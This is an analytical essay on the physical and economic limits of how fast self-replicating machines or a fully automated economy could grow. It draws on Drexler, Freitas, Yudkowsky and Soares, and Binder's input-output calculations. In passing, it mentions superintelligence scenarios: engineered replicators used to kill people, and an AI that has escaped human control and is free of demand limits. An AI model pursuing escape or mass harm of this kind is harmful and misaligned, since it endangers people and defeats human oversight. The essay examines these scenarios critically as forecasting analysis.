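# Physical limits on how fast an advanced AI could rebuild the material world

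## What is claimed, and the arithmetic of doubling

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task, including science and engineering. Some writers who expect such systems also expect them to rebuild much of the physical world within days or weeks, by designing machines that make more machines. The central idea is the replicator, which is any machine, factory or organism that can make a working copy of itself. Bacteria are replicators, but no existing factory is, because every factory buys tools, parts and labour from elsewhere. Closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that a replicator can supply itself.

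Replicators matter here because repeated doubling can turn a small number of them into an enormous number. How long each doubling takes and what eventually stops the growth depend on energy, materials, heat and machine design.

### Forty years of claims

The claim of "days" goes back to *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986), which described assemblers, machines smaller than a living cell that would build objects by putting atoms and molecules in chosen positions. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" of this kind could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", though he added "at least if we make no preparation". The scenario became widely known as "gray goo". Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, called it global ecophagy, meaning the conversion of all living matter into copies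 of a nanoscale replicator.

Drexler had worked out the speed earlier in the book. He assumed a replicator of one billion atoms that places a million atoms per second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion of them. In less than a day they would weigh a ton, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before". Drexler was illustrating both exponential growth and its limits. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of replicator designs, reprints the passage only up to the one-ton figure.

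Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, brought the idea into the debate on superintelligence. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he imagined "diamondoid bacteria, that replicate with solar power and atmospheric CHON" (carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen). They would ride the jet stream and hide in human bloodstreams. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the computational physicist titotal (2023) traced the phrase to a Twitter post by Yudkowsky in September 2021 and found no scientific literature that uses it. Yudkowsky's passage gives no doubling time. It describes a way to kill people, which might take only a very small mass of machines, whereas rebuilding the planet is a much larger job.

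*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives specific numbers. They describe tiny factories that double in number every hour, and they cite Freitas for machines that could black out the sky in less than three days while consuming the whole biosphere. In a footnote, they call Freitas's figure a middling estimate and say that the physical limit, starting from a single replicator, might be three hours or thirty days, but is "almost surely not three years".

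Davidson and Hadshar use a similar phrase in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, but they start from robots and factories. An industrial explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth of physical production once machines can do all the work of making more machines. They expect the stock of robots to double in about a year at first. By analogy with fruit flies and rats, they expect the amount of physical labour to end up "potentially doubling in days or weeks". These "days" are the time for one doubling, whereas Drexler meant the time for the whole job.

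The slower estimates come from economic data. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US industrial accounts to calculate that a fully automated economy using present production methods could double its output roughly every year. In the third part of his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he shortens this to four to eight months for an economy that reorganises production for speed. Most economists expect far less growth. Binder sums up their view in the first part of the series as "a few percentage points at best", and cites a 2024 analysis by Daron Acemoglu, who put AI's contribution to US GDP at about 1% over a decade. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect held AI for ten years at its 2023 abilities, which it has already surpassed.

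The economists' figures are forecasts of GDP, which depends on prices, whereas Binder's measure physical output. Binder also assumes full automation, and he reads the economists' low forecasts as an unstated prediction that it will not happen. That reading is fair, but it leaves open how likely full automation is. One forum user, reposting Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

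### Growth rate and doubling time

A stock grows exponentially when its increase at each moment is proportional to its size. If the stock starts at mass M₀ and has growth rate g, its mass after time t is

M(t) = M₀ × e^(g × t)

The growth rate, g, is the fraction by which the stock grows per unit of time under continuous compounding. The doubling time equals ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by g. A growth rate of 0.69 per year therefore means one doubling a year. At 0.03 per year, roughly what economists would call 3% growth, a doubling takes 23 years.

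The time an expansion takes is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. Suppose the seed, the first set of machines from which a self-replicating system grows, has a mass of one tonne. Freitas puts the mass of all living things at about 5×10¹⁵ kg, which is 5×10¹² times the mass of the seed. Since 2⁴² is about 4.4×10¹², the seed needs slightly more than 42 doublings to match the biosphere. It needs about 72 to match the Earth, whose mass, calculated from its radius and mean density, is about 6×10²⁴ kg.

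| Doubling time | Growth rate | One tonne to the mass of the biosphere | One tonne to the mass of the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 60 per day | 12 hours | 20 hours |
| 1 day | 0.69 per day | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 0.05 per day | 1.6 years | 2.8 years |
| 1 year | 0.69 per year | 42 years | 72 years |

At 3% growth a year, a one-tonne seed would take nearly a thousand years to reach the mass of the biosphere. The times in the table depend much more on the doubling time than on the target mass. The Earth is about a billion times as massive as its biosphere, but reaching that mass takes only 30 more doublings. A larger seed also makes little difference, since starting with a thousand tonnes instead of one saves only ten doublings.

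Such growth also looks harmless until late. If a stock doubles daily and matches the biosphere's mass on day 42, it has about a thousandth of that mass on day 32.

Freitas starts much smaller, from a single replicator of 1.7×10⁻¹⁸ kg. He stops at 1.2×10¹⁵ kg because he assumes the machines are made largely of carbon, which makes up about 23% of living matter. That growth takes 109 doublings. With a replication time of 100 seconds, he gets 7,600 seconds for the whole conversion, or 76 replication times. There are fewer replication times than doublings because his formula, e^(t/τ), where τ is the replication time, assumes that every finished component goes to work at once, before the copy around it is complete, so the stock doubles every 0.69 τ. If each copy has to be complete before it starts work, which Freitas thinks is simpler in practice, the stock doubles once per τ and the conversion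 takes about three hours instead of two.

The range that Yudkowsky and Soares give can be converted into doubling times using the same 109 doublings. Three hours for the whole biosphere implies a doubling time of about 100 seconds, and thirty days implies between six and seven hours. Their example of hourly doubling would take four and a half days. Three years would correspond to ten days per doubling, so "almost surely not three years" amounts to saying that physics permits replicators to double faster than every ten days, on average, all the way up to the scale of the biosphere.

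### What the example leaves out

Every row of the table assumes that replicators can find whatever they need wherever they are. Half of the final mass is added in the last doubling. For a stock that doubles every 1,000 seconds and ends at the mass of the biosphere, that means taking in 2.5 billion tonnes of material per second across the globe. Replicators surrounded by other replicators have no material left to work on. Freitas notes that a population growing only at its outer edge may grow polynomially, which is far slower than exponential growth.

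Incomplete closure has a similar effect. Suppose the one-tonne seed can make 99% of each copy by mass and imports the rest, such as computer chips and bearings. The first copy needs 10 kg of imports. By the time the replicators match the biosphere in mass, they have used 50 billion tonnes of imports. Unless the outside suppliers double at the same pace, the replicators soon grow only as fast as the suppliers can deliver.

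The slowest part of a system can hold back the rest even when the system imports nothing. A reader of Binder's first instalment argued that output of the most advanced chips might be hard to double every year with current technology, and so might limit how fast everything else grows. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital such an economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by expanding the chip sector. He conceded that he had not looked into the question in detail.

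The table also holds the doubling time fixed. Forethought expects it to shrink, because production usually gets cheaper as an industry produces more. Davidson and Hadshar judge from cost records in chemicals, hardware, energy and other sectors that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and each of the first three takes a year, then the next three take 18 months in total, the three after that take nine months, and the total time stays under six years however many doublings follow.

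No real process can follow that curve for long, so something outside the formula has to end it. Davidson and Hadshar base their bound on the final speed on animals, since in good conditions fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They answer the objection that robots might fill the Earth before doubling became that fast with a rough calculation that extends the cost trends, in which the doubling time falls below a day first. Cost records from ordinary industries are reasonable evidence about the next few doublings but very weak evidence about the fortieth.

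### Delay, doubling time and ceiling

Three quantities decide how long a transformation takes: the delay before fast doubling starts, the doubling time once it has started, and the ceiling at which doubling stops. If the doubling time stays constant, they combine as

total time = delay + doubling time × log₂(ceiling ÷ seed)

The delay is the time needed to invent, test and build the seed. It can be long even when no further invention is needed. Binder estimates that if human-level AI arrived today, total production would still need several years to double, because present-day industry makes many consumer goods and few of the machine tools and robots that an automated economy would start from. The delay is far less certain for machines built atom by atom. titotal doubts that anyone can build them, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to need little time for experiments.

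Which of these quantities matters most depends on the doubling time. If replicators double every day but take five years to develop, they match the biosphere after five years and six weeks, and doubling twice as fast would save only three weeks. If they double once a year, growth takes 42 years, and the five years of development add comparatively little. A transformation within days therefore requires a very short development time as well as very fast machines, and evidence about the speed of bacteria or molecular arms doesn't show how long the machines would take to develop.

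A limited stock, such as the carbon in living things, caps the total mass of replicators, while a limited flow, such as the sunlight that reaches the ground, caps how fast they can work. Once they use all of the flow, their growth stops being exponential. The time to finish is then the remaining work divided by the rate of work the flow supports, and a shorter doubling time no longer helps. Freitas's paper shows how much a limit can lengthen the process. His formula alone allows conversion of the biosphere in about two hours, but he finds that a conversion slow enough to warm the planet by only 4 °C would take about 20 months.

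### Physical limits, engineering limits and choices

Hard physical limits apply to any designer, however intelligent. Machines cannot contain more carbon than they collect, use more energy than they receive, or work without giving off heat. Engineering limits, such as the time builders now take to put up a factory, depend on a particular design, and a better design can move them.

Physical and engineering limits are easy to confuse. The fact that no industry has ever doubled in a week is weak evidence about what physics allows. Some bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, which proves that physics allows such speed for a bacterium in a rich broth, but not that it does for a machine that digests rock or makes computer chips. An engineering improvement can also run into physical limits. Freitas considers molecular arms that move a hundred times faster than Drexler's and might cut the replication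 time to one second, but they would give off much more heat and make more errors, and he thinks one second is probably out of reach.

Apart from physical limits, people's choices could also slow growth. Output that people consume cannot build more machines, and Binder calculates that an automated economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months instead of every year. Governments could also ban or ration the robots. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because production could move to any country that allowed it and the profits would be enormous.

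Another reader of his series asked why output should keep doubling while humans stay in control: "who is buying a car every other day?" The replies cited arms races and projects to remake the world for an ideology or a religion, both of which would always have uses for more machines. The reader accepted that such growth was technologically possible but doubted that it was the normal extension of present economics. Consumer demand would not limit a superintelligence that had escaped human control.

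## How fast today's industry could copy itself without human workers

A car plant cannot build another car plant, but the mines, mills, power stations and machine shops of a whole industrial economy together make nearly everything that new ones contain. The main thing they cannot make is workers. If machines did all the work, the economy would be a replicator, and statistics on present-day industry would show roughly how fast it could copy itself. Binder's doubling time of about a year comes from such statistics.

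### What industries buy from one another

An input-output table is a government account of what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used them to study how fast industry could remobilise for war. Today the US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers into tables. The newest detailed tables cover 2017.

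Each column of the table is like a recipe for one industry's product. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists how many dollars of electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds, and how fast they wear out. All the entries are in dollars, but they are detailed enough that they track physical quantities, such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, fairly closely.

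Everything an economy produces has one of five uses. Industries use it up in making other goods, install it as new capital, or install it to replace capital that has worn out. Otherwise households consume it or foreigners buy it. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* expresses this as a balance equation, with one line for each good:

x = A x + B (dx/dt) + D x + c + e

Here x is the list of annual outputs. A contains the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output. B contains the stock of capital goods that each industry needs per dollar of annual output, so B (dx/dt) is the new capital required when output rises. D x is the replacement of worn-out capital, c is household consumption and e is exports.

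The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. To find it, set consumption and exports to zero and let every industry grow at the same rate g. The equation becomes

x − A x − D x = g B x

The left side is the output that remains after industries have supplied one another and replaced what wore out. The right side is the new capital they need to grow at rate g. Growing at the maximum rate requires one particular mix of industries. An economy with any other mix has too much of some goods and too little of others, and has to rebalance before it can grow that fast.

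### A two-industry example

Suppose an economy has only two industries. One makes materials, which both industries use up. The other makes machines, which both industries need as capital. Making $1 of materials a year uses up 20 cents of materials and requires $2 worth of machines. Making $1 of machines a year uses up 40 cents of materials and requires $1 worth of machines. Machines lose a tenth of their value every year.

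The mix that grows fastest makes twice as many machines as materials by value:

| | Materials industry | Machine industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual output | $50 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion |
| Materials used up | $10 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| Machines in use | $100 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |

The two industries together use all $50 billion of materials. Of the $100 billion of new machines, $20 billion replace worn-out ones and $80 billion add to the stock. Adding $80 billion a year to a stock of $200 billion gives a growth rate of 0.40 per year, so this economy doubles every 21 months.

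Running the machines for twice as many hours halves the stock needed, so $100 billion of machines can make $100 billion of new ones a year, of which only $10 billion replace worn-out machines. The growth rate rises to 0.90 per year, and the economy doubles in about nine months. Growth more than doubles because the machines in this example wear out with age, however hard they work. Binder makes the same assumption, but estimates that letting wear rise with output would lower his growth rates by about 2.5 percentage points for round-the-clock staffing and about nine points for plants that never stop.

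Actual economies grow far more slowly than this because, as Binder points out, extra factories are of little use today without extra workers to staff them. Households therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most investment only replaces old capital.

### From free labour to a realistic rate

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder runs the same calculation on 398 sectors of the US economy. He includes public roads, water systems and power plants, which raise the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

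Binder calculates growth at four levels of plant use. "Current" use is the level recorded in government surveys. At "full production", plants keep their existing shifts but leave no machine idle. "Emergency" use means staffing plants around the clock, as in wartime, with pauses for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. At the theoretical maximum, plants run 168 hours a week without pause. He expects a robot economy to run between the last two levels.

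He then adds the cost of replacing the economy's workers. A robot body costs $30,000 in his central case and works nearly every hour of the year, so it does the work of about four full-time employees. At $30 an hour, that work is worth about $260,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in about six weeks. For computing, he uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a million billion operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. Since people work only about 2,000 hours a year, one server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 of them. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, while 130 workers at $70,000 each cost $9 million a year.

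The growth rates below are per year, and each row adds one correction to the row above it.

| | Current | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours | Doubling time at emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
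| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |
| Household consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 26 months |

Robots and computing make little difference in the central case, but they matter more if Binder has underestimated their cost. With robot bodies at $300,000 and ten times as much computing per worker, growth at emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the doubling time rises to 18 months. That fall of two-fifths is significant, although Binder writes in his later article that a tenfold cost increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly". The case is not far-fetched, since he puts the present price of humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though he expects mass production to bring it down.

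Computing is the less certain of the two costs, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand. Binder, commenting on a forum as djbinder, accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could be "a strong drag on economic growth", though he expected them to fall quickly. In his central case, replacing a dollar of annual wages takes about five cents of data-centre capital. A thousandfold increase would raise that to $50, and most of the economy's effort would then go into building data centres.

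The result is similar in other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data were faulty, he found rates from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France. The same method gave 0.54 for the United States. He told a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that he had found no reliable data for China but would expect somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour.

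These rates all apply to a different mix of industries from today's. At the maximum growth rate, machinery makes up 17% of output compared with 1% today, and construction makes up almost 20% compared with 5%. While production shifts towards that mix, the first doubling of energy output takes about four years, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

### If people still have to do some of the work

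Binder assumes that machines can do every task in production. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because workers displaced by machines could move to the tasks that remained. Twentyfold growth takes a little over four doublings, or about five years at 14 months each. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then.

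That argument works only if the displaced workers can do the remaining task. Many people could learn to load a machine within weeks, but far fewer could learn to repair the most delicate equipment in a chip plant. Rare skills would run short long before production had grown twentyfold.

The economists Jones and Tonetti forecast much slower growth by modelling automation one task at a time. They find that automation speeds up economic growth, but that the acceleration is "remarkably slow". They attribute this to "weak links", tasks that are still done by slowly improving human workers and that other tasks cannot easily replace. Their model follows an economy as it automates, whereas Binder's growth rates apply to a fully automated economy. Both could be right, in which case growth would stay modest until the last important tasks were automated and then rise sharply. The speed of the build-up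 would then depend a good deal on how hard those last tasks were to automate.

### Consumption and demand

Household consumption makes the largest single difference in the table. Binder estimates it with a standard economic model in which people weigh consuming now against consuming more later. Consumption cuts growth at emergency use from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, which gives a doubling time of 26 months. His article gives a shorter time, 20 months, for an economy that reinvests half its output. That is close to what half the free-labour rate would give before accounting for mining costs and lags.

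Weak demand is unlikely to stop the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings, or about seven years at the slower rate. But people might not be able to pay for the goods they want. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* pointed out that robots could drive down wages while the boom drove up the prices of energy and raw materials.

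Beyond that point, Binder's argument relies on rivalry between countries. If two countries start with equal output and can each grow at 0.80 per year, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the second's output after two years. Input-output tables can't be used to predict whether governments would respond by building more, because that depends on politics.

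### Why lags cost more when growth is fast

A lag is the time between committing materials or energy to a product and that product starting to work. Steel in a half-built factory produces nothing, and the faster the economy grows, the more output is lost by leaving it there. If the economy doubles every year and the factory takes a year to finish, the same steel could have gone into machines that would have doubled in number by the time the factory opened. A lag of length L therefore multiplies the effective cost of a capital good by e^(g × L), where g is the economy's continuous growth rate. For a one-year lag, that is about 1.03 at 3% growth a year and 2 at one doubling a year.

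A delay before new machines start work reduces growth by a larger fraction in a faster-growing economy. If each new machine in the two-industry example waits six months before it starts work, the growth rate of the slower version falls from 0.40 to about 0.33 per year, a loss of roughly a fifth. In the version that runs its machines twice as long, growth falls from 0.90 to 0.63 per year, a loss of almost a third.

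The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows where this leads, using an economy with a single industry. If a unit of capital makes r units of new capital per year, and each new unit waits for a time L, then the growth rate satisfies

g = r × e^(−g × L)

With a six-month lag and r = 1 per year, this economy doubles in about 12 months. Machines a hundred times as productive would cut that to about six weeks, or to two and a half days if there were no lag. Once lags are as long as the doubling time, better machines help very little, and further speed has to come from shorter lags.

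For present industry, Binder assumes lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment, which are too short to have such a drastic effect. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. The average lag is about half the construction time, because builders install some materials only at the end. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish a factory in three to six months. Even with lags of two years for structures and six months for equipment, and without the mining correction, the economy would grow at 0.46 per year and double in 18 months.

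### Chips and the limits of coarse data

Chip production is a harder case because the machines it requires are few and slow to make. When a reader raised this problem, Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital such an economy needs. That reply depends on how well his tables represent the chip industry, and he admitted in the same exchange that he might miss a bottleneck because chips are "hidden within a larger sector".

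The data give some reason for that worry. The purchase tables have 398 sectors, but the figures for how much equipment each industry needs cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives every detailed sector the average of its broad industry. A chip plant therefore counts as no more equipment-heavy than electronics manufacturing in general, although a modern one is among the most expensive kinds of factory in the world.

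*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* describes a specific bottleneck, the extreme ultraviolet light machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. According to the article, the Dutch company ASML can make about 65 of these machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. ASML also depends on specialised suppliers that have their own limits. The article assumes that AI does all the engineering and planning but that no humanoid robots are available, so the bottleneck is partly due to a shortage of manual labour that Binder's economy would not have.

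If production took up the whole lead time of about 15 months, the delay would roughly double the effective cost of each machine at a growth rate of 0.59 per year. An economy that spends only a small part of its output on such machines could afford that. Binder also argues that long lead times often reflect a queue of orders, which a larger industry would clear, and he counts only production time.

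No amount of money would let an industry expand as fast as the others, though, if a supplier's skill took years to reproduce. An input-output model would miss this limit because it assumes that any industry can keep up as long as it gets its inputs. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that using older kinds of chips might avoid part of the problem. On present evidence, chips could well slow some of the early doublings, but no one has shown that they would hold the whole economy to a much lower growth rate.

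### Production reorganised for speed

The first part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017. Companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they bought durable machines and hired few people. An automated economy would face the opposite conditions, with cheap labour and costly delays. The third part examines how much faster such an economy could grow if it chose again from methods that exist or once existed.

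The starting rate in this part is 0.68 per year at emergency use, compared with 0.59 in the first part. It assumes no improvements in production methods. Binder leaves out the correction for costlier mining and energy, and he gives each industry its own lags, shortened to the fastest anyone has demonstrated, with no time for permits. He also calculates the rates before subtracting any household consumption, so they are not directly comparable with the bottom rows of the earlier table.

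Binder is most confident about removing whatever exists only for human workers. A mining company without employees needs no offices, payroll department or driver's cabs, and it buys no lunches. Without these costs the growth rate rises to 0.88 per year. Three further changes are less certain:

- Every plant could be managed more like the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more from its inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the spread between strong and weak plants.
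- Buildings and machines could be cheaper and wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so nearly all of that machine's working life comes when it no longer matters.
- Industries could use more labour and less equipment, since robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage.

With all four changes, Binder gets 1.28 per year, or 1.41 on bolder assumptions about cheap equipment. Little evidence supports the bolder assumptions. The AI model Claude estimated how far each type of capital good could be simplified, and Binder says no empirical numbers support those estimates. The evidence on swapping equipment for labour comes from small changes in wages, but he applies it to a fall of more than 90%. He warns readers not to take the results based on these assumptions too seriously.

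Historical tables provide a better check, because people actually produced goods in those ways. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more workers than a modern one but tied up less capital per tonne, which would be an advantage if labour were almost free. Binder compared 97 kinds of goods across tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 and had a computer choose the best method for each. When he used only the goods he could compare most reliably, in units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, and removed the costs of human presence, he got 1.12 per year. With the full set of goods and the further savings from management and cheaper equipment, he got 1.69 to 1.84.

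Binder's central range of 1 to 2 per year means industry would double every four to eight months. The lower half has fairly solid support, but the upper half depends on several uncertain savings all working together. He doubts that existing or past methods could go much faster. At his fastest rate, a thousandfold expansion would take more than three years.

Individual industries look much faster than the economy as a whole. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long each industry's capital takes to produce enough output to replace itself, including everything it needs indirectly. This takes about ten days for computing, 18 days for iron and steel, and a month for machine tools and for present electricity generation, though today's solar panels would take far longer. The whole economy can grow no faster than 1.15 per year, which means doubling in about seven months,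 because industries need each other's output to expand. A steelworks needs buildings, machines and power lines as well as steel, and the firms that make those need more steel. Free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only to about 1.5 per year.

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that industry could copy itself much faster with existing technology if everything were smaller. The reader roughly estimated that a machine shop that makes all its own machines doubles in about a year with human staff. Many industrial processes speed up in proportion as the equipment shrinks, and the reader estimated that a shop at one-fifth scale, running around the clock with cheaper equipment, would double in about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors do not follow this rule, and the small shop would at first make only small goods. No industry has worked this way, so the estimate has not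 been tested in production.

### A second estimate, starting from robots

In Forethought's research note, Davidson and Hadshar get a similar result by two simpler methods. The first compares the physical capital of US manufacturers with the value they add each year, which is the value of their products minus what they buy from other firms. In 2022 the capital was worth about twice the annual value added, which Davidson and Hadshar read as a doubling time of about two years. If each new factory started work as soon as it was finished, and nothing wore out, the capital would double in about 17 months.

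The two-year estimate ignores wages, which make up roughly half the cost of making capital goods, and this makes it too short. But automated factories could also run at night, which they think would more than make up for the omission. Better management by AI might shorten the time by another factor of two to four. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A US manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. The method assumes that a robot does six times as much work, because it works around the clock and is as productive as the best workers, so it earns $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

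Davidson and Hadshar think this is too fast, for reasons that also explain why Binder's six-week robot payback does not lead to a six-week doubling. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of factories must double every year, each one has to pay for itself in a year, and the charge becomes ten times as large. Builders would also have to finish new factories in weeks instead of the one to two years they now need. These corrections raise the doubling time to between one and two years. It falls to about a year or less once AI replaces the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

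The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and his collaborator Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the first method, and they put less weight on the second. The first method also leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that manufacturers depend on, which Binder's tables include. The note's main text puts the initial doubling time at about a year, but its appendix ends with "on the order of a few years".

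### The fastest growth on record

The actual number of robots has grown much more slowly. Forethought puts its most recent doubling at six years. The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and at that pace the next doubling would take eight years. China's stock has grown faster, passing 1 million in 2021 and reaching 2 million in 2024, according to China Daily (2025).

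Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have spread faster, at times doubling about every two years, according to Davidson and Hadshar. American wartime aircraft production grew faster still, from roughly 13,000 aircraft a year in 1940 to 86,000 in 1943. That is a doubling about every 13 months, but output rose only to about 96,000 in 1944. The quickest recent example is AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of those being sold has been doubling in less than a year. Part of that growth comes from better chips, so the amount of material going into them has grown more slowly.

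In all these cases, a small industry grew by drawing on a much larger economy. Aircraft makers took workers, aluminium and machine tools from other industries, and could not have kept doubling once those ran short. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, but existing suppliers made its machines. These examples show how fast one industry can grow when others support it, but not that all industries could grow at that rate together.

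Whole economies have been several times slower. The essay *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* gives two of the fastest national cases. South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13.2% a year at its peak, and China's electricity production grew by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007. At those rates, each would double in five to six years. A complete industrial base that doubled every year would be far outside historical experience.

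That record is consistent with Binder's calculation, because all of those economies depended on human workers. But it shows that the Von Neumann growth rate reveals little about actual growth as long as industry still needs those workers. By Binder's own figures, the American Von Neumann rate has more than halved since 1947, so the United States of 1947 could in principle have doubled its industry even faster than it could today. It actually grew far more slowly, because it had a limited number of workers and spent most of its output on consumption. Binder's calculation does not estimate when automation will end the shortage of workers, or how much output people will then choose to reinvest, so the forum user was right that it gives little indication of how likely such growth is.

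## Designs for factories that build copies of themselves

A national economy can make nearly all of its own equipment, but it is an enormous replicator. Since the 1940s, mathematicians and engineers have tried to design much smaller ones. A compact seed factory might be ready sooner than a rebuilt economy, and it could grow wherever energy and raw materials were available.

### Von Neumann's replicator

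The mathematician John von Neumann described how a machine could copy itself by using one set of instructions twice. The machine first follows the instructions to build a new machine, and then duplicates them without interpreting them, as a photocopier duplicates a page. Because the instructions are simply duplicated, they don't have to describe themselves. This answers an old argument that no machine can copy itself, which says that the machine would need a description of itself, and that this description, being part of the machine, would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

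Von Neumann's design has a constructor that builds whatever the instructions describe, a copier that duplicates the instructions, and a controller. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the controller runs the constructor and copier in turn, and the offspring receives its own copy of the instructions, so it can repeat the cycle.

Von Neumann described a physical self-replicating machine, the kinematic machine, only informally. As NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes it, the machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and reads instructions from a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, and throws it back if not. Once it has the right part, it looks for the next one and joins the two. When the new body is complete, the machine copies its tape into the offspring and switches it on.

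Von Neumann later proved that self-copying works for patterns on a grid whose squares can each be in one of 29 states. The proof shows that self-copying is logically possible but doesn't indicate how fast it could happen. The kinematic machine also relies on a supply of finished parts, and the task becomes trivial if those parts are complex enough. For example, the NASA team imagined a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot.

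### Four engineering designs

Later designers had to work out where the parts would come from. A team at a 1980 NASA summer study designed a factory that would make them from lunar soil. In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a desert colony of small robots called auxons, which Freitas and Merkle describe in their survey. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues modelled a lunar industry that becomes self-sufficient in stages (*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, 2016). Borgue and Hein designed a spacecraft that would copy most of itself from asteroid material (*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, 2020). All four designs run on solar power.

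| Design | Seed mass | Share made on site | Time per copy | Left undesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 100 tonnes | All, in principle | 1 working year | Electronics production |
| Lackner and Wendt | About 20 kg, apparently for one unit | Most, from common elements | 3 to 6 months | Make-up of the robots and chip plant |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes, with more sent later | All by the sixth generation | 2 years per generation | Machines of later generations |
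| Borgue and Hein | 70 kg | About 70% | None given | Details of the copying process |

The NASA factory would be a disc 120 metres across under a canopy of solar cells. Robots would dig up soil and melt some of the ground into paving slabs. Chemical plants would extract metals and other elements, furnaces would cast them into parts, and lasers would finish the parts. Other robots would then assemble new machinery at the edge of the disc.

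The factory's mass and copying time were both starting assumptions. The NASA team chose 100 tonnes partly because rockets could plausibly land that much on the Moon, and took one year as a trial value. It then estimated that the machinery needed to make 100 tonnes of parts a year would weigh between 63 and 146 tonnes. That range includes the assumed mass, but the estimates for some items were far less certain than the total. The casting and machining equipment, for example, could weigh between 137 kg and 20 tonnes. The lower total also leaves out three tonnes that the team tentatively allowed for making electronics.

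In a paper on the same design, Freitas and Zachary (1981) wrote that output could reach about a million tonnes a year in ten years. Those are working years, equal to twenty calendar years in NASA's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the lunar night. The figure also depends on new machines starting work as soon as they are made, before their factory is complete. If they have to wait until then, output after the same twenty years is only 51,200 tonnes a year.

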